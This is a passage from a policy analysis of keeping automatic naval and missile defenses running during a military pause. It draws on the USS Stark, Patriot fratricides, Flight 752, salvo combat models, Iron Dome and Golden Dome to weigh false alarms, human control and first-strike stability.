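A rule based on the target, as in the hold column, lets a force act against incoming munitions but not against whatever launched them, so the launcher can fire again.

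Engineers could instead separate the two functions by where the weapon takes effect, for example by treating its use as defensive within five kilometers of a protected ship or on the home side of a border. This comes closest to Jervis's idea of keeping the other side out, and the American directive's exemption for local defense also relies partly on location. The criterion works better on land than in a strait, where states may disagree about which water belongs to whom.

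The last option is a trigger, which allows the force to act only after the other side has done something specific, such as firing a missile at it. Self-defense law often works like this. But a trigger doesn't limit what the force may do in response. A loosely written trigger would have allowed North to fire its two missiles over the loss of one drone.

The table shows whether each rule would keep the defensive use of a system and stop its offensive use.

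| System | By weapon | By target | By place | By trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SM-6 | No, one missile does both | Yes, except against explosive boats | Only if enemy ships stay outside the zone | No, it could hit a ship after an attack |
| Mk 41 launcher | Yes, if the list names missiles instead of launchers | Yes | Yes, since a Tomahawk would fly out of the zone | No |
| Patriot ambush | No | Yes, but bombers become safe too | Yes, if the zone excludes enemy airspace | Partly, since it would protect aircraft until they attack |
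| Counter-battery fire | Yes, howitzers stop and interceptors stay on | Yes | Yes, if the enemy's guns are outside the zone | No, it permits return fire |
| Jamming | No | Yes for a missile's homing radar, no for a ship's radar | No, radio waves cross the boundary | Partly, since it limits when jamming happens |
| Interceptor drones | No | Yes, if the software can recognize targets | Mostly | No |
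| Radars and networks | No | No | No | No |

The target rule settles the most cases, but it requires the most capable software and gives up the most protection. A place rule is useful mainly as a second check. Suppose South's software mistakes a North ship for an incoming drone. If it may fire only at objects within five kilometers, the mistake is harmless while the ship is 30 kilometers away. A trigger works best combined with a target rule, so that South's ships may fire only at munitions, and only once they are heading for a ship on the protected list.

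None of the four rules settles the case of radars and networks, because the rules limit what a force does to someone else, and a radar contributes to an attack just by collecting data. South can limit where that data goes, but it can't discard everything that would help an attack and still keep what it needs to defend a ship.

### Short-range defense against incoming munitions

Offensive and defensive functions are said to be easiest to separate in short-range weapons that shoot at incoming munitions. Such a gun, with a range of two kilometers, counts as defensive under all four rules because it belongs on the list of weapons that stay on, its target is an incoming missile, it engages close to the ship, and the missile's approach triggers it. It also passes the test taken from tanks, since it would be useless against an opponent who never fired.

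The short range does most of the work here. A fort is defensive because it can't move, but a ship's gun moves with the ship, so it stays defensive only while the two sides keep their distance. If *R* is the gun's reach, *v* the speed at which the ships approach each other and *t* the time for which the label has to hold, the distance between them at the start must be more than

*R* + *v* × *t*

In the strait, a South ship sailing straight at North's stationary ships at 15 meters a second would need about 31 minutes to get within its gun's two-kilometer range. The hold column's ban on moving closer to the other group prevents this. An area-defense missile with a 200-kilometer range can reach all of North's ships from the start, so no rule about distance can make it harmless, and whether it counts as defensive depends entirely on the software.

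Some point-defense weapons are not purely defensive. Newer versions of the Phalanx gun can also fire at small boats and helicopters, and a navy would have to decide whether to leave that mode on during a pause. Leaving it on protects the ship from explosive boats but endangers any patrol boat or rescue helicopter that comes too close. Slow attack drones pose a similar problem because they are hard to tell from reconnaissance drones. The claim that defensive functions can be separated from offensive ones is therefore strongest for defense against fast missiles, which are hard to mistake for anything else on radar and leave no time for a person to decide.

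Even a gun that can hit only such missiles might help its owner attack by weakening the retaliation, much as Egypt's air defenses covered its 1973 attack on Israel. But the gun can't hit North's ships at 30 kilometers, whereas the radar that guides it provides no assurance that South's other weapons can't.

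## What has happened when automatic defenses were held back or left on

Naval crews have had reason not to leave their point defense on through a pause, because an automatic defense may shoot down an airliner or a friendly jet. But if the crew holds it back, it may be useless when a missile comes. Both kinds of mistake have killed people, and official investigators have examined several of them in detail.

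### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of May 17, 1987, the frigate USS Stark was patrolling international waters in the Persian Gulf. Iran and Iraq were at war, but the United States was not fighting either of them. An Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet antiship missiles at the frigate, apparently by mistake. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The Stark's Phalanx point-defense gun stayed in standby throughout the attack.

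Rear Admiral Grant Sharp completed a formal investigation that June. In the copy that the U.S. Navy (2018) made available, censors have removed his opinions, but his findings of fact give approximate times for what the crew did:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:50 pm | The sailor who operates the Phalanx leaves for the toilet without telling the officer in charge of the ship's defense |
| 9:03 | A radar operator asks to radio a warning to the jet, about 80 kilometers away, and the officer tells him to wait |
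| 9:05 | The jet turns toward the ship, and nobody in the command center notices |
| 9:07 | The jet fires its first missile; the officer sees the turn on radar and sends for the captain |
| 9:08 | The jet fires again; the crew radio two warnings and start arming the launchers for chaff, which decoys radar-guided missiles |
| 9:09 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart |

The crew had about two minutes after the first launch, and spent much of that time getting ready. The officer told an ensign to take over the weapons control console, but the ensign first had to ask the ship's second-in-command to get up from it. Arming the chaff launchers took a sailor about 45 seconds because he had to go up on deck. A lookout reported an incoming missile, but nobody passed the report to the officer.

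The rules of engagement hadn't required this restraint. They included the line "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Briefers had also warned the crew that an indiscriminate attack was a significant danger. But the crew were used to Iraqi jets flying past. Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in nine months and struck 40 ships, none of them American warships, according to a 1988 analysis published by the U.S. Naval Institute.

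The captain, Glenn Brindel, thought he had set a readiness condition called III Yellow, but the officers in the command center thought it was III White. According to the Naval Institute analysis, this mismatch is why the weapons console wasn't already running.

Three days after the attack, Brindel gave a different account in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. He said the crew normally kept the Phalanx in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that weren't hostile. In manual mode the gun can track a target, but a person has to fire it. He said the crew were switching the gun to automatic when the first missile hit. Sharp found that nobody had taken the gun out of standby, even into manual, and that Brindel had been in his cabin, not in the command center as he told reporters. Sharp's findings are better evidence because his team questioned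 the people involved and checked their accounts against radio recordings. Still, later cases show that Brindel's reason for avoiding automatic mode was sensible.

The gun had no chance of stopping the missiles in standby, but it's less clear whether automatic mode would have saved the ship. The investigators thought the combat system as a whole would have, if the crew had used it properly. They concluded that Brindel "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, while he blamed the ship's electronics. But the Phalanx had been intermittently failing one of its tests, and the crew hadn't test-fired it since March 22. The missiles also approached near the edge of the area it could cover, and the ship never turned to give it a better shot.

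Another American ship, the destroyer USS Coontz, had met the same threat three days earlier, when an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles. The crew asked the pilot to identify himself. While they waited for an answer, they turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The Mirage never turned toward them. This shows that a crew could raise a ship's readiness without firing, though this pilot may not have been about to attack.

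On July 3, 1988, fourteen months after the attack on the Stark, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in the same region, shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 and killing all 290 people on board. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman listed the Stark among the incidents that formed the background to the shootdown. The Vincennes's captain decided to fire, so the engagement wasn't automatic, but every captain in the Gulf knew by then that waiting could get a crew killed.

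### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks. The first was a British Tornado, shot down on March 22, and both of its crew members died. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, so the Patriot crew thought the battery was under attack. US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had failed.

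What commanders did next is told by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army. As Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains, they wanted a second look before anything fired, so they ordered the batteries to put their launchers in standby. But the batteries' engagement software stayed in automatic mode. A Patriot battery therefore had two separate settings, which combined like this:

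| Engagement mode | Launchers in standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Nothing fires | The battery fires when an operator authorizes it |
| Automatic | Nothing fires | The battery fires unless an operator stops it |

While the launchers are in standby, both modes have the same result, so a commander who forgot which mode a battery was in would see no difference until the launchers returned to ready.

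On April 2, a Patriot battery reported a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

Both accounts of the missile report agree that the crew was responding to a missile that didn't exist, but they differ on the cause. An AI Incident Database entry reproduces a press report of Central Command's summary, in which the battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. In his account, there was no missile where the computer showed one, and the interceptor's own radar searched for it and found the jet instead. The Defense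 Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, cautions that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned the Army as early as 1992 against relying on Patriot's automatic mode.

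The change to standby was a partial pause. The commanders kept the sensors and targeting software running and blocked only the last step, as a small program that withholds power from a launcher would. This reliably stops a weapon but makes restarting dangerous, because if the software keeps choosing targets during the pause, restoring power to the launcher can release an engagement that nobody has checked. A safer design would drop any pending engagement when the pause ends and restart in semi-automatic mode, but that would take seconds that a ship with a missile already close might not have.

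After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defense. This was stricter than weapons hold, which still allows self-defense. According to Hawley, a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so the order in effect disabled Patriot. Within two weeks, commanders had overcorrected for a defense that fired too easily. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

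### Flight 752

The case closest to a pause happened in Iran on January 8, 2020. Five days earlier, the United States had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Iran responded by firing ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq housing American troops, then put its air defenses on alert in case the United States struck back. About four hours after the missile attack, Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran. A Revolutionary Guard crew fired two short-range missiles at it, killing all 176 people on board.

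Both governments were already de-escalating. Iran's foreign minister announced that morning that the country had concluded its response, and President Trump said later in the day that Iran appeared to be standing down. But the defenses near Tehran were still on alert for an American attack, which never came.

Iran's accident investigators said in their 2021 report that the crew had moved their missile system without realigning its radar. The radar's bearings were off by 107 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator tried to report the target to his command center, but the message didn't get through, and he fired without the approval that Iranian procedures required. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated. It held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible for putting the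 flight at risk, and criticized Iran for leaving the airspace open to airliners and for supporting its account with too little evidence.

If Iran's account is right, a person made the final decision, so the disaster doesn't show that automatic fire is more dangerous than a human operator. The human approval rule failed because the link was down, and a recall order in the strait might fail for the same reason. When the link is down, a crew member who believes he has seconds to live may not follow the rule to wait.

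A simple software check on speed might have helped. The misaligned radar gave the wrong direction, but it should still have measured the target's speed correctly. The airliner was climbing at about 140 meters a second, well below the 200-meter-a-second trigger proposed earlier for South's guns. But the same trigger wouldn't protect a fast fighter returning to its carrier.

### Mistaken shootdowns since 2024

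On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea, the USS Harry S. Truman. Both aviators ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at a second F/A-18 and narrowly missed. The ships had been defending against Houthi missiles and drones from Yemen, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the returning jets for antiship missiles. The Navy's investigation, published a year later, found that the captain had been wrong to fire given the information he had. It also cited faults in identification systems and too little training with the rest of the group.

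Three days after that shootdown, Russian air defenses near Grozny damaged an Azerbaijan Airlines passenger jet during a Ukrainian drone attack. The jet crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that two Russian missiles had exploded near the plane.

In early March 2026, during the Iran war, US Central Command announced that Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters while Iran was attacking Kuwait with missiles and drones. All six aviators ejected safely. Later press reports attributed the shootdowns to the pilot of a Kuwaiti fighter, not a ground-based missile battery. If they are right, the incident is evidence of how easily people misidentify aircraft in crowded skies, but we can learn little from it about automatic defenses.

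These cases are few, and investigators studied them because something went badly wrong. There is usually no public inquiry when a crew holds fire on an aircraft that turns out to be harmless, or when a gun in automatic mode stops a missile as designed. Near misses can also stay hidden. So these cases can show how such mistakes happen, but not whether holding defenses back is generally more dangerous than leaving them on. None of them involved an agreed pause.

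The Patriot record is more informative because it includes the successes. The Defense Science Board reports that nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending. The batteries engaged all nine, eight clearly successfully and one probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Switching Patriot off in March 2003 would have saved three aviators, but many more people on the ground might have died.

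### Why a pause makes false alarms more common

Those nine engagements took place over 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile. Misidentifying even a tiny share of those flights could lead Patriot to shoot down a friendly aircraft. When real threats are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, which is known as the base-rate problem.

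In a pause, aircraft may keep flying while missile attacks nearly stop. The following illustration starts from the 2003 figures of two mistaken engagements in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. The rest is invented. Suppose the error rate stays the same, the defense intercepts every real missile, and 41,000 sorties are flown in each case.

| Real missiles | Mistaken engagements | Share of engagements that are mistaken |
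|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 18 percent |
| 3 | 2 | 40 percent |
| 1 | 2 | 67 percent |
| 0 | 2 | 100 percent |

The defense is as accurate in the last row as in the first. It makes two mistakes in both, but the last row has fewer real missiles, so the share of mistakes is higher. To bring that share back down to 18 percent with one real missile, engineers would have to make the system nine times less likely to mistake an aircraft for a missile.

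The real error rate is very uncertain because the estimate is based on two events. Many of the sorties never came near a Patriot battery, while some aircraft passed several. The number of military flights might also fall during a pause. If it fell by half and there was one real missile, half of the engagements would be mistaken. But airliners might return at the same time, and they were still flying from Tehran on the morning Flight 752 was shot down. No American attack came that night, so the last row of the table applies to the Iranian crews, and any engagement would have been a mistake.

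It doesn't follow that a crew should ignore an alarm that is probably false. Suppose that one alarm in three is real, as in the third row, that a missile would kill 37 people as on the Stark, and that an interceptor always destroys what it is fired at. Let *p* be the chance that the target is a missile and *n* the number of people aboard if it is an aircraft. Counting only lives, firing is better when

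37 × *p* > *n* × (1 − *p*)

The crew should fire on a jet with two people aboard, because *p* only has to exceed about 5 percent, but not on an airliner with 176 people, where it has to exceed about 83 percent. This crude calculation leaves out the chance that a mistaken shot restarts the fighting, but it suggests that a defense under a pause order needs stricter rules where airliners fly, instead of one threshold for every target.

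Frequent false alarms also help explain why crews hold defenses back. The main operator of the Stark's electronic warning system had switched off its audible missile alarm because he found it went off too easily and distracted him. GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a US Defense Department review of the 1991 Gulf War, counts at least 60 false missile alarms around Kuwait, besides the times when Patriots fired at false targets. If a crew hears only false alarms for a week of a pause, it will be tempted to switch off the alarm too, although trusting every alarm risks shooting down an airliner.

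### Crews trained to trust the machine

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the Army thought Patriot had done well against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 war, and that units afterward taught the crews who operated it in 2003 to react quickly and not to question the computer. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had also concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had atrophied. The Army's board of inquiry considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard."

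More training might not be enough. The general who asked for Hawley's study described a Patriot operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay alert through such a shift and then step in at the right moment. He also thinks an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, regardless of the rules on human control. A long pause would mean many such shifts, and the sailors on watch might never see a real missile.

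The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot's operators more involvement and control. The Army has since added another check on decisions to fire and teaches crews to question the computer's output. But Hawley reports that crews still made similar mistakes in later tests, especially when events did not go as expected.

More human control would probably have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown, because the battery would have waited for someone to authorize the shot. On the Stark, the gun also needed someone to act before it could fire, and the sailor who operated it wasn't there. Hawley accepts that crews need a high level of automation against a large missile attack. The Defense Science Board likewise considered Patriot's automatic protocol suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft. A navy can't count on knowing which of these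 situations will follow a pause. If the pause ends in a surprise attack, the crew may have to switch from close human control to a high level of automation in less time than the Stark's ensign took to get a seat at his console.

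## Whether defenses kept running shield an attacker

North has reason to worry about any defenses South leaves on during a pause, because they would also weaken North's reply if South attacked first. Even modest defenses can cause this worry. Suppose North has 40 missiles and South can stop 10. If North launched all 40, 30 would get through. But if South struck first and destroyed 30 of North's missiles before they could launch, South's defenses could stop the remaining 10. Strategists call such a weakened reply ragged retaliation.

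### How the argument began with nuclear missiles

Nuclear strategists worked this out during the Cold War. *Stability*, a classified American paper from 1958, argued that stability depended on each side's fear of annihilation unless there were near-perfect arms controls or an effective defense against intercontinental missiles. In the 1960s the Pentagon asked Glenn Kent, then an Air Force brigadier general, how far interceptors, shelters and other measures could limit the damage from a nuclear attack. According to his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, he concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such defenses with a larger attack that cost less than they did. The study helped shift US policy toward a secure second strike, meaning that enough weapons would survive an attack to retaliate.

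In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territories against ballistic missiles. Each could protect two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area per side. If both knew that retaliation would get through, neither would gain by attacking or need more missiles to overcome the other's defenses. Soviet leaders did not accept this at first. US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recalled that when he proposed limiting defenses at a 1967 summit, Premier Alexei Kosygin answered angrily that defense was moral and offense immoral.

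President Ronald Reagan came closer to Kosygin's view in March 1983, when he proposed a defense that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. But he acknowledged in the same speech that defenses "paired with offensive systems" could "be viewed as fostering an aggressive policy." The Soviet marshal Sergei Akhromeyev wrote in Pravda in 1985 that the program would let the United States strike first and hope to block the retaliation. Time had warned in 1983 that it could be dangerous for one side to near deployment first, especially before any cuts in offensive weapons.

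Supporters of strategic defense answered that if both sides had only offensive missiles, each might fear losing its missiles on the ground in a severe crisis and launch them in a panic. The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* therefore traced crisis instability to the absence of defenses.

### Measuring the temptation to strike first

Researchers at RAND, an institute that works for the US military, tried to quantify the dispute. Wilkening and Watman took up the subject in *Strategic defenses and first-strike stability* (1986), and Kent, who had joined RAND after retiring from the Air Force, worked on it for several years. RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, which he and David Thaler published in 1989, defines first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower perceives the other as having a motive to strike first. A government that doesn't intend to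 attack can therefore still undermine stability by acquiring a shield, if its rival concludes that the government could now attack and suffer little retaliation.

To estimate first-strike stability, analysts compare two imagined wars that differ only in who strikes first. If the outcomes are very different, both sides have a reason to strike first. Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* that nationwide missile defenses generally erode stability. But they thought a thin defense could handle an accidental launch or an attack by a third country without eroding stability. The first phase of Reagan's program seemed to go beyond a thin defense.

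*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) found that the types of weapons and how each side bases them matter more than the total number, so cutting offensive forces could make a first strike more tempting. If that also holds for a pause, how much a navy reassures its opponent would depend more on which weapons it stops than on how many.

Kent and DeValk (1986) argued in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival* that the superpowers could move to strong defenses without passing through a dangerous period. They thought this was less likely if the defenses were themselves vulnerable, or if both sides kept building silo-destroying weapons without making their own forces harder to destroy.

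### Ten ships against ten

For ships, Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, offers a model simple enough to work by hand. It treats a battle as an exchange of salvos. In each one, the number of ships the defender loses is

(*m* × *A* − *i* × *D*) / *h*

where *A* is the number of attacking ships, *m* the missiles each one fires, *D* the number of defending ships, *i* the missiles each one intercepts, and *h* the hits needed to disable a ship. A negative result counts as zero.

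To apply this to the strait, we count each ship and its strike boats as one unit with one missile. Each side has ten units, and two hits disable a unit. We assume each unit with working defenses stops 0.5 missiles on average. If both sides have defenses and South strikes first, North stops five of South's ten missiles, and the other five disable 2.5 units. North's remaining 7.5 units fire back, South stops five of those missiles, and the other 2.5 disable 1.25 units.

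The result depends on who has defenses:

| Who has defenses | Victim's losses | Missiles in the reply | Missiles the striker stops | Striker's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Both sides | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Only the striker | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the victim | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 3.75 |

When both sides have defenses, the striker loses fewer ships but also destroys fewer. For any equal level of defense *i*, up to one interception per ship, the victim loses 5 × (1 − *i*) ships and the striker loses half as many. Neither side can attack without losing ships until the defenses are so good that an attack does no damage.

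When only the striker has defenses, it disables five ships and loses none. Its defenses would have stopped only half of a full salvo, but they stop all of a ragged one. If South is the side with defenses, striking first saves it 2.5 ships compared with being struck first, the same as when neither side has defenses. But attacking now compares better with peace, because South loses no ships by attacking.

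North can also calculate that it loses five ships if it waits for South's free attack and 3.75 if it strikes first, so it has a reason to strike early even if it would prefer peace. A one-sided shield can therefore make both sides more likely to attack.

A pause can create this situation without anyone building a new weapon. If the circuit breaker trips and North's default is a full stop while South's is a hold, only South has working defenses. South's strike boats are paused too, but software can restore their permission in a second. If both navies default to a hold, a surprise attack disables 2.5 ships, compared with five if both shut everything down. In this example, stability is greatest when both sides keep their defenses running, lower when neither does, and lowest when only one does.

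Even if both sides leave their defenses on, the side with stronger defenses may be able to attack without losing a ship. If South's ships stop 0.8 missiles each and North's stop 0.3, South's attack disables 3.5 of North's ships, and North's reply of 6.5 missiles disables none of South's.

### What the model leaves out

Hughes meant the model for comparing warships of equal cost, since nobody can know how and where they will fight. It isn't a forecast of a battle in the strait, and it leaves out several things that affect whether a shielded attacker would really escape without losses.

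One thing Hughes's salvo model omits is chance, which *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat* (Armstrong, 2005) adds. Suppose each of South's ten ships has a 50 percent chance of stopping one missile and no chance of stopping more. On average, South still stops five. But there is a 38 percent chance that it stops fewer and at least one of North's five missiles gets through. A government considering a nuclear attack would find that risk too high, because one warhead can destroy a city. An admiral might accept it, so an imperfect shield may be more tempting in a conventional conflict than in a nuclear one.

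The missiles may also tend to succeed or fail together. When Armstrong later checked the model against simulations of 486 scenarios, it was generally accurate, but less so when outcomes were linked in this way. In the strait, a software fault shared by all of South's ships could let the whole reply through.

The model also assumes that the victim waits to be hit. A missile takes 100 seconds to cross the strait, so a victim that noticed the launch could fire all ten of its own before any landed. Without defenses, both sides would then lose five ships, and going first would gain nothing. During a pause the victim's strike boats have no permission to fire, and an officer would have to restore it within those 100 seconds. (Letting software restore it automatically has dangers of its own.)

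Another simplification is to treat a ship and its strike boats as one target. If South hits only the crewed ships, North's uncrewed boats survive and can retaliate at full strength, provided someone can still give the order. To prevent that, South would have to find and hit the boats too.

### Protecting the reply

Whether a defense encourages attack depends heavily on what it protects. A defense of the attacker's own cities reduces the retaliation it has to fear. Point defense around missile silos lets more missiles survive to retaliate, so attacking first achieves less. Silos are also easier to defend than cities because they can withstand more. The ABM Treaty allowed each side to defend one silo field. The United States defended one in North Dakota, but shut the site down in 1976 after a few months of operation.

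Suppose a first strike would destroy 90 of a country's 100 missiles, leaving ten to retaliate with. If the attacker has interceptors around its cities that can stop ten missiles, they would stop the entire retaliation. But if interceptors around the country's silos save another 20 missiles, it can retaliate with 30, and 20 would get through.

This distinction mostly disappears on a warship, which is like both a city and a silo because it carries the crew and helps direct the missiles. South's guns preserve its ability to reply if North attacks, and they also protect South from North's reply if South attacks. An uncrewed strike boat is more like a silo. A gun that protects only the boat preserves South's ability to reply without protecting its sailors, although South could also use the boat to attack.

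The range of the defenses still matters. Hughes's formula pools the interceptions as if any ship could stop any missile, which roughly describes area defense. With point defense, each gun protects only its own ship, and the side that replies can concentrate its fire on a few ships. In the case where only South has defenses and strikes first, North has five missiles left and sends two at each target, so it attacks 2.5 ships. Their guns stop 1.25 missiles, and the guns on South's other ships are too far away to help. The remaining 3.75 missiles disable about 1.9 ships, so South can no longer attack without losses.

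But point defense also protects the victim less. If both sides have only guns, a concentrated first strike disables 3.75 ships instead of 2.5. Even so, North should be less alarmed if South keeps its guns on than if South keeps long-range interceptors ready to protect the whole group.

### When the interceptors run out

Defenses also protect an attacker only until their interceptors run out. If South has only five interceptors, they stop North's first reply of five missiles. If North's five surviving ships then fire another missile each, that salvo disables 2.5 of South's ships. An attacker that expects a long war therefore can't count on keeping the protection it has on the first day.

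Israel fought Iran for 12 days in June 2025. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) counts Israel's missile defense as a success, but a strained one. Israel's military said it intercepted 86 percent of the Iranian missiles, according to Bermant's *Why Missile Defense Now Raises the Risk of War* (2026). At least 33 Israelis still died, and the war severely depleted Israel's stock of interceptors. The United States helped by using about 150 THAAD interceptors and 80 SM-3s, according to *Israel Needs Time Before Another Iran War* (2026), from the Libertarian Institute, which opposes such wars.

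A shortage of interceptors can make a government more cautious, but it can also be a reason to attack the source of the fire, as in counter-battery fire, so that fewer interceptors are needed. The newsletter Forever Wars' *Interceptors Versus Missiles* (2026) interprets the 2026 American and Israeli campaign against Iran's launchers and missile factories as an attempt to improve the balance of interceptors against missiles. During a long pause punctuated by small attacks, South's admiral might likewise want to sink North's strike boats while South still had interceptors.

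### Restraint and long wars under Iron Dome

Since 2011 Israel has used Iron Dome to shoot down short-range rockets heading for populated areas. Hamas, its opponent in Gaza, has nothing comparable, so only one side is shielded, as in the most dangerous case of the salvo model. But Hamas could never have disarmed Israel by striking first, so Iron Dome is better evidence about how a shielded government behaves than about a race to shoot first.

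Some of that evidence suggests that defenses encourage restraint. The Strategy Bridge's *The Strategic Implications of Effective Population Defense Against Ballistic Missiles* says that before Iron Dome, rockets threatened Israeli towns, ceasefires soon broke down, and Israel could respond only by escalating. Bermant argues that Iron Dome removed the need for a ground offensive when Hamas fired rockets at Israeli cities in 2012. In April 2024 Israel and its partners intercepted nearly all of some 320 Iranian missiles and drones, using several systems besides Iron Dome, and President Biden reportedly told Israel's prime minister to "take the win." Lawfare's *Missile Defense in the Israel-Hamas War* also argues that missile defense may prevent a broader war.

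Some critics think the shield made Israel too passive. Lieberman (2025) argues that relying on Iron Dome seemed cheaper than a ground war, so Hamas remained undeterred before its attack of October 7, 2023. Two experts quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Iron Dome's success may inadvertently weaken Israeli deterrence* similarly blame Iron Dome for complacency. But +972 Magazine's *Iron Dome*, a March 2026 commentary, argues that missile defenses have radically reduced the cost of going to war. Bermant thinks this happened in June 2025, when confidence in the shield helped persuade Israel's leaders that they could attack Iran and withstand the retaliation.

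These accounts can be reconciled. A shield makes it easier both to wait and to attack, so what a government does depends on what it already wanted to do. Iron Dome was working in both 2012 and 2014, but Israel held back its ground forces in 2012 and sent them into Gaza during the seven-week war of 2014.

Two versions of a statistical study of the conflict reported different results. In *Deterrence Through Response Curves*, Berman, Khadka and colleagues (2024) sorted UN security reports from 2007 to 2017 into 1,168 episodes of violence. For each side they estimated a response curve, which shows how much damage it tends to inflict after suffering a given amount. They expected Iron Dome to shift the Gazan curve toward less violence by making it harder for militants to do damage. Their April 2024 draft found no shift, which they called surprising, although major Israeli operations did shift the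 curve. The version that the National Bureau of Economic Research published later that year reports that missile defense did make the Gazan response less aggressive, as they had expected.

The later version deserves more weight, but a finding that reverses between drafts is fragile. The draft also excludes the fighting during Israel's three major operations in the period, so we can't use it to judge whether Iron Dome made those campaigns longer or easier to start, which is the critics' main worry.

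### Golden Dome

The United States is now planning the kind of nationwide defense it gave up in 1972. It left the ABM Treaty in 2002 but built only a small system, mainly against North Korea. According to Payne (2025), in *The Twelve-Day War*, no administration since 1976 had deployed defenses against Russian or Chinese strategic missiles. President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which began the project now called Golden Dome, set out to stop attacks from any country. Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* supports the project and notes that the order also aims to guarantee a "secure second-strike capability." Golden Dome is therefore meant to protect the country's ability to retaliate and also to shield the country from an enemy's retaliation.

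General Michael Guetlein, who runs the project, described a narrower start in September 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage is due by 2028 and would defend against hostile smaller states and against decapitation, a surprise attack on the leaders who would order a reply. This stage resembles the thin defense that Kent and Thaler thought compatible with stability, and the defense around a capital that the ABM Treaty allowed each side. A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed energy.

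Nobody outside the Pentagon can say with confidence what the whole project will cost. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that carried out the full order, while Guetlein says his program will cost $185 billion over 10 years. The Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office, and Congress may not fund Trump's full request for 2027. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) warns that the project could cause an arms race without providing the protection it promises.

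Russia and China jointly called Golden Dome an obvious threat to strategic stability in May 2026, according to *Русия и Китай критикуват САЩ заради "Златния купол" на Тръмп*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa based on Reuters. It also cites the budget office's conclusion that either country could overwhelm even the finished system. But the system might still stop a ragged retaliation, one launched with only the missiles that survived a first strike. China has about 460 intercontinental missiles, by a count the Atlantic Council cites. If an American first strike destroyed 90 percent of them (an invented figure), 46 would remain. A hundred interceptors, fired in pairs, could engage them all if each missile carried one warhead and no decoys.

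War on the Rocks' *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* argues that even a shield that doesn't work would be dangerous, because opponents prepare for what it might become. After the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia developed weapons to evade or penetrate American defenses, including a nuclear-armed underwater drone. The article adds that opponents fear a shield more when its owner also has weapons that could help destroy their missiles before launch. South similarly has strike boats alongside its defensive guns. North can't see how many interceptors South has left or how well they work, so a cautious North admiral will assume that South's defenses are good.

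## How an opponent could tell that a force is only defending

If South could prove that its strike boats were paused, North would have less reason to fear the defenses South keeps running. But when South switches its force from free to hold, only a setting in each boat's computer changes, and North can't see it.

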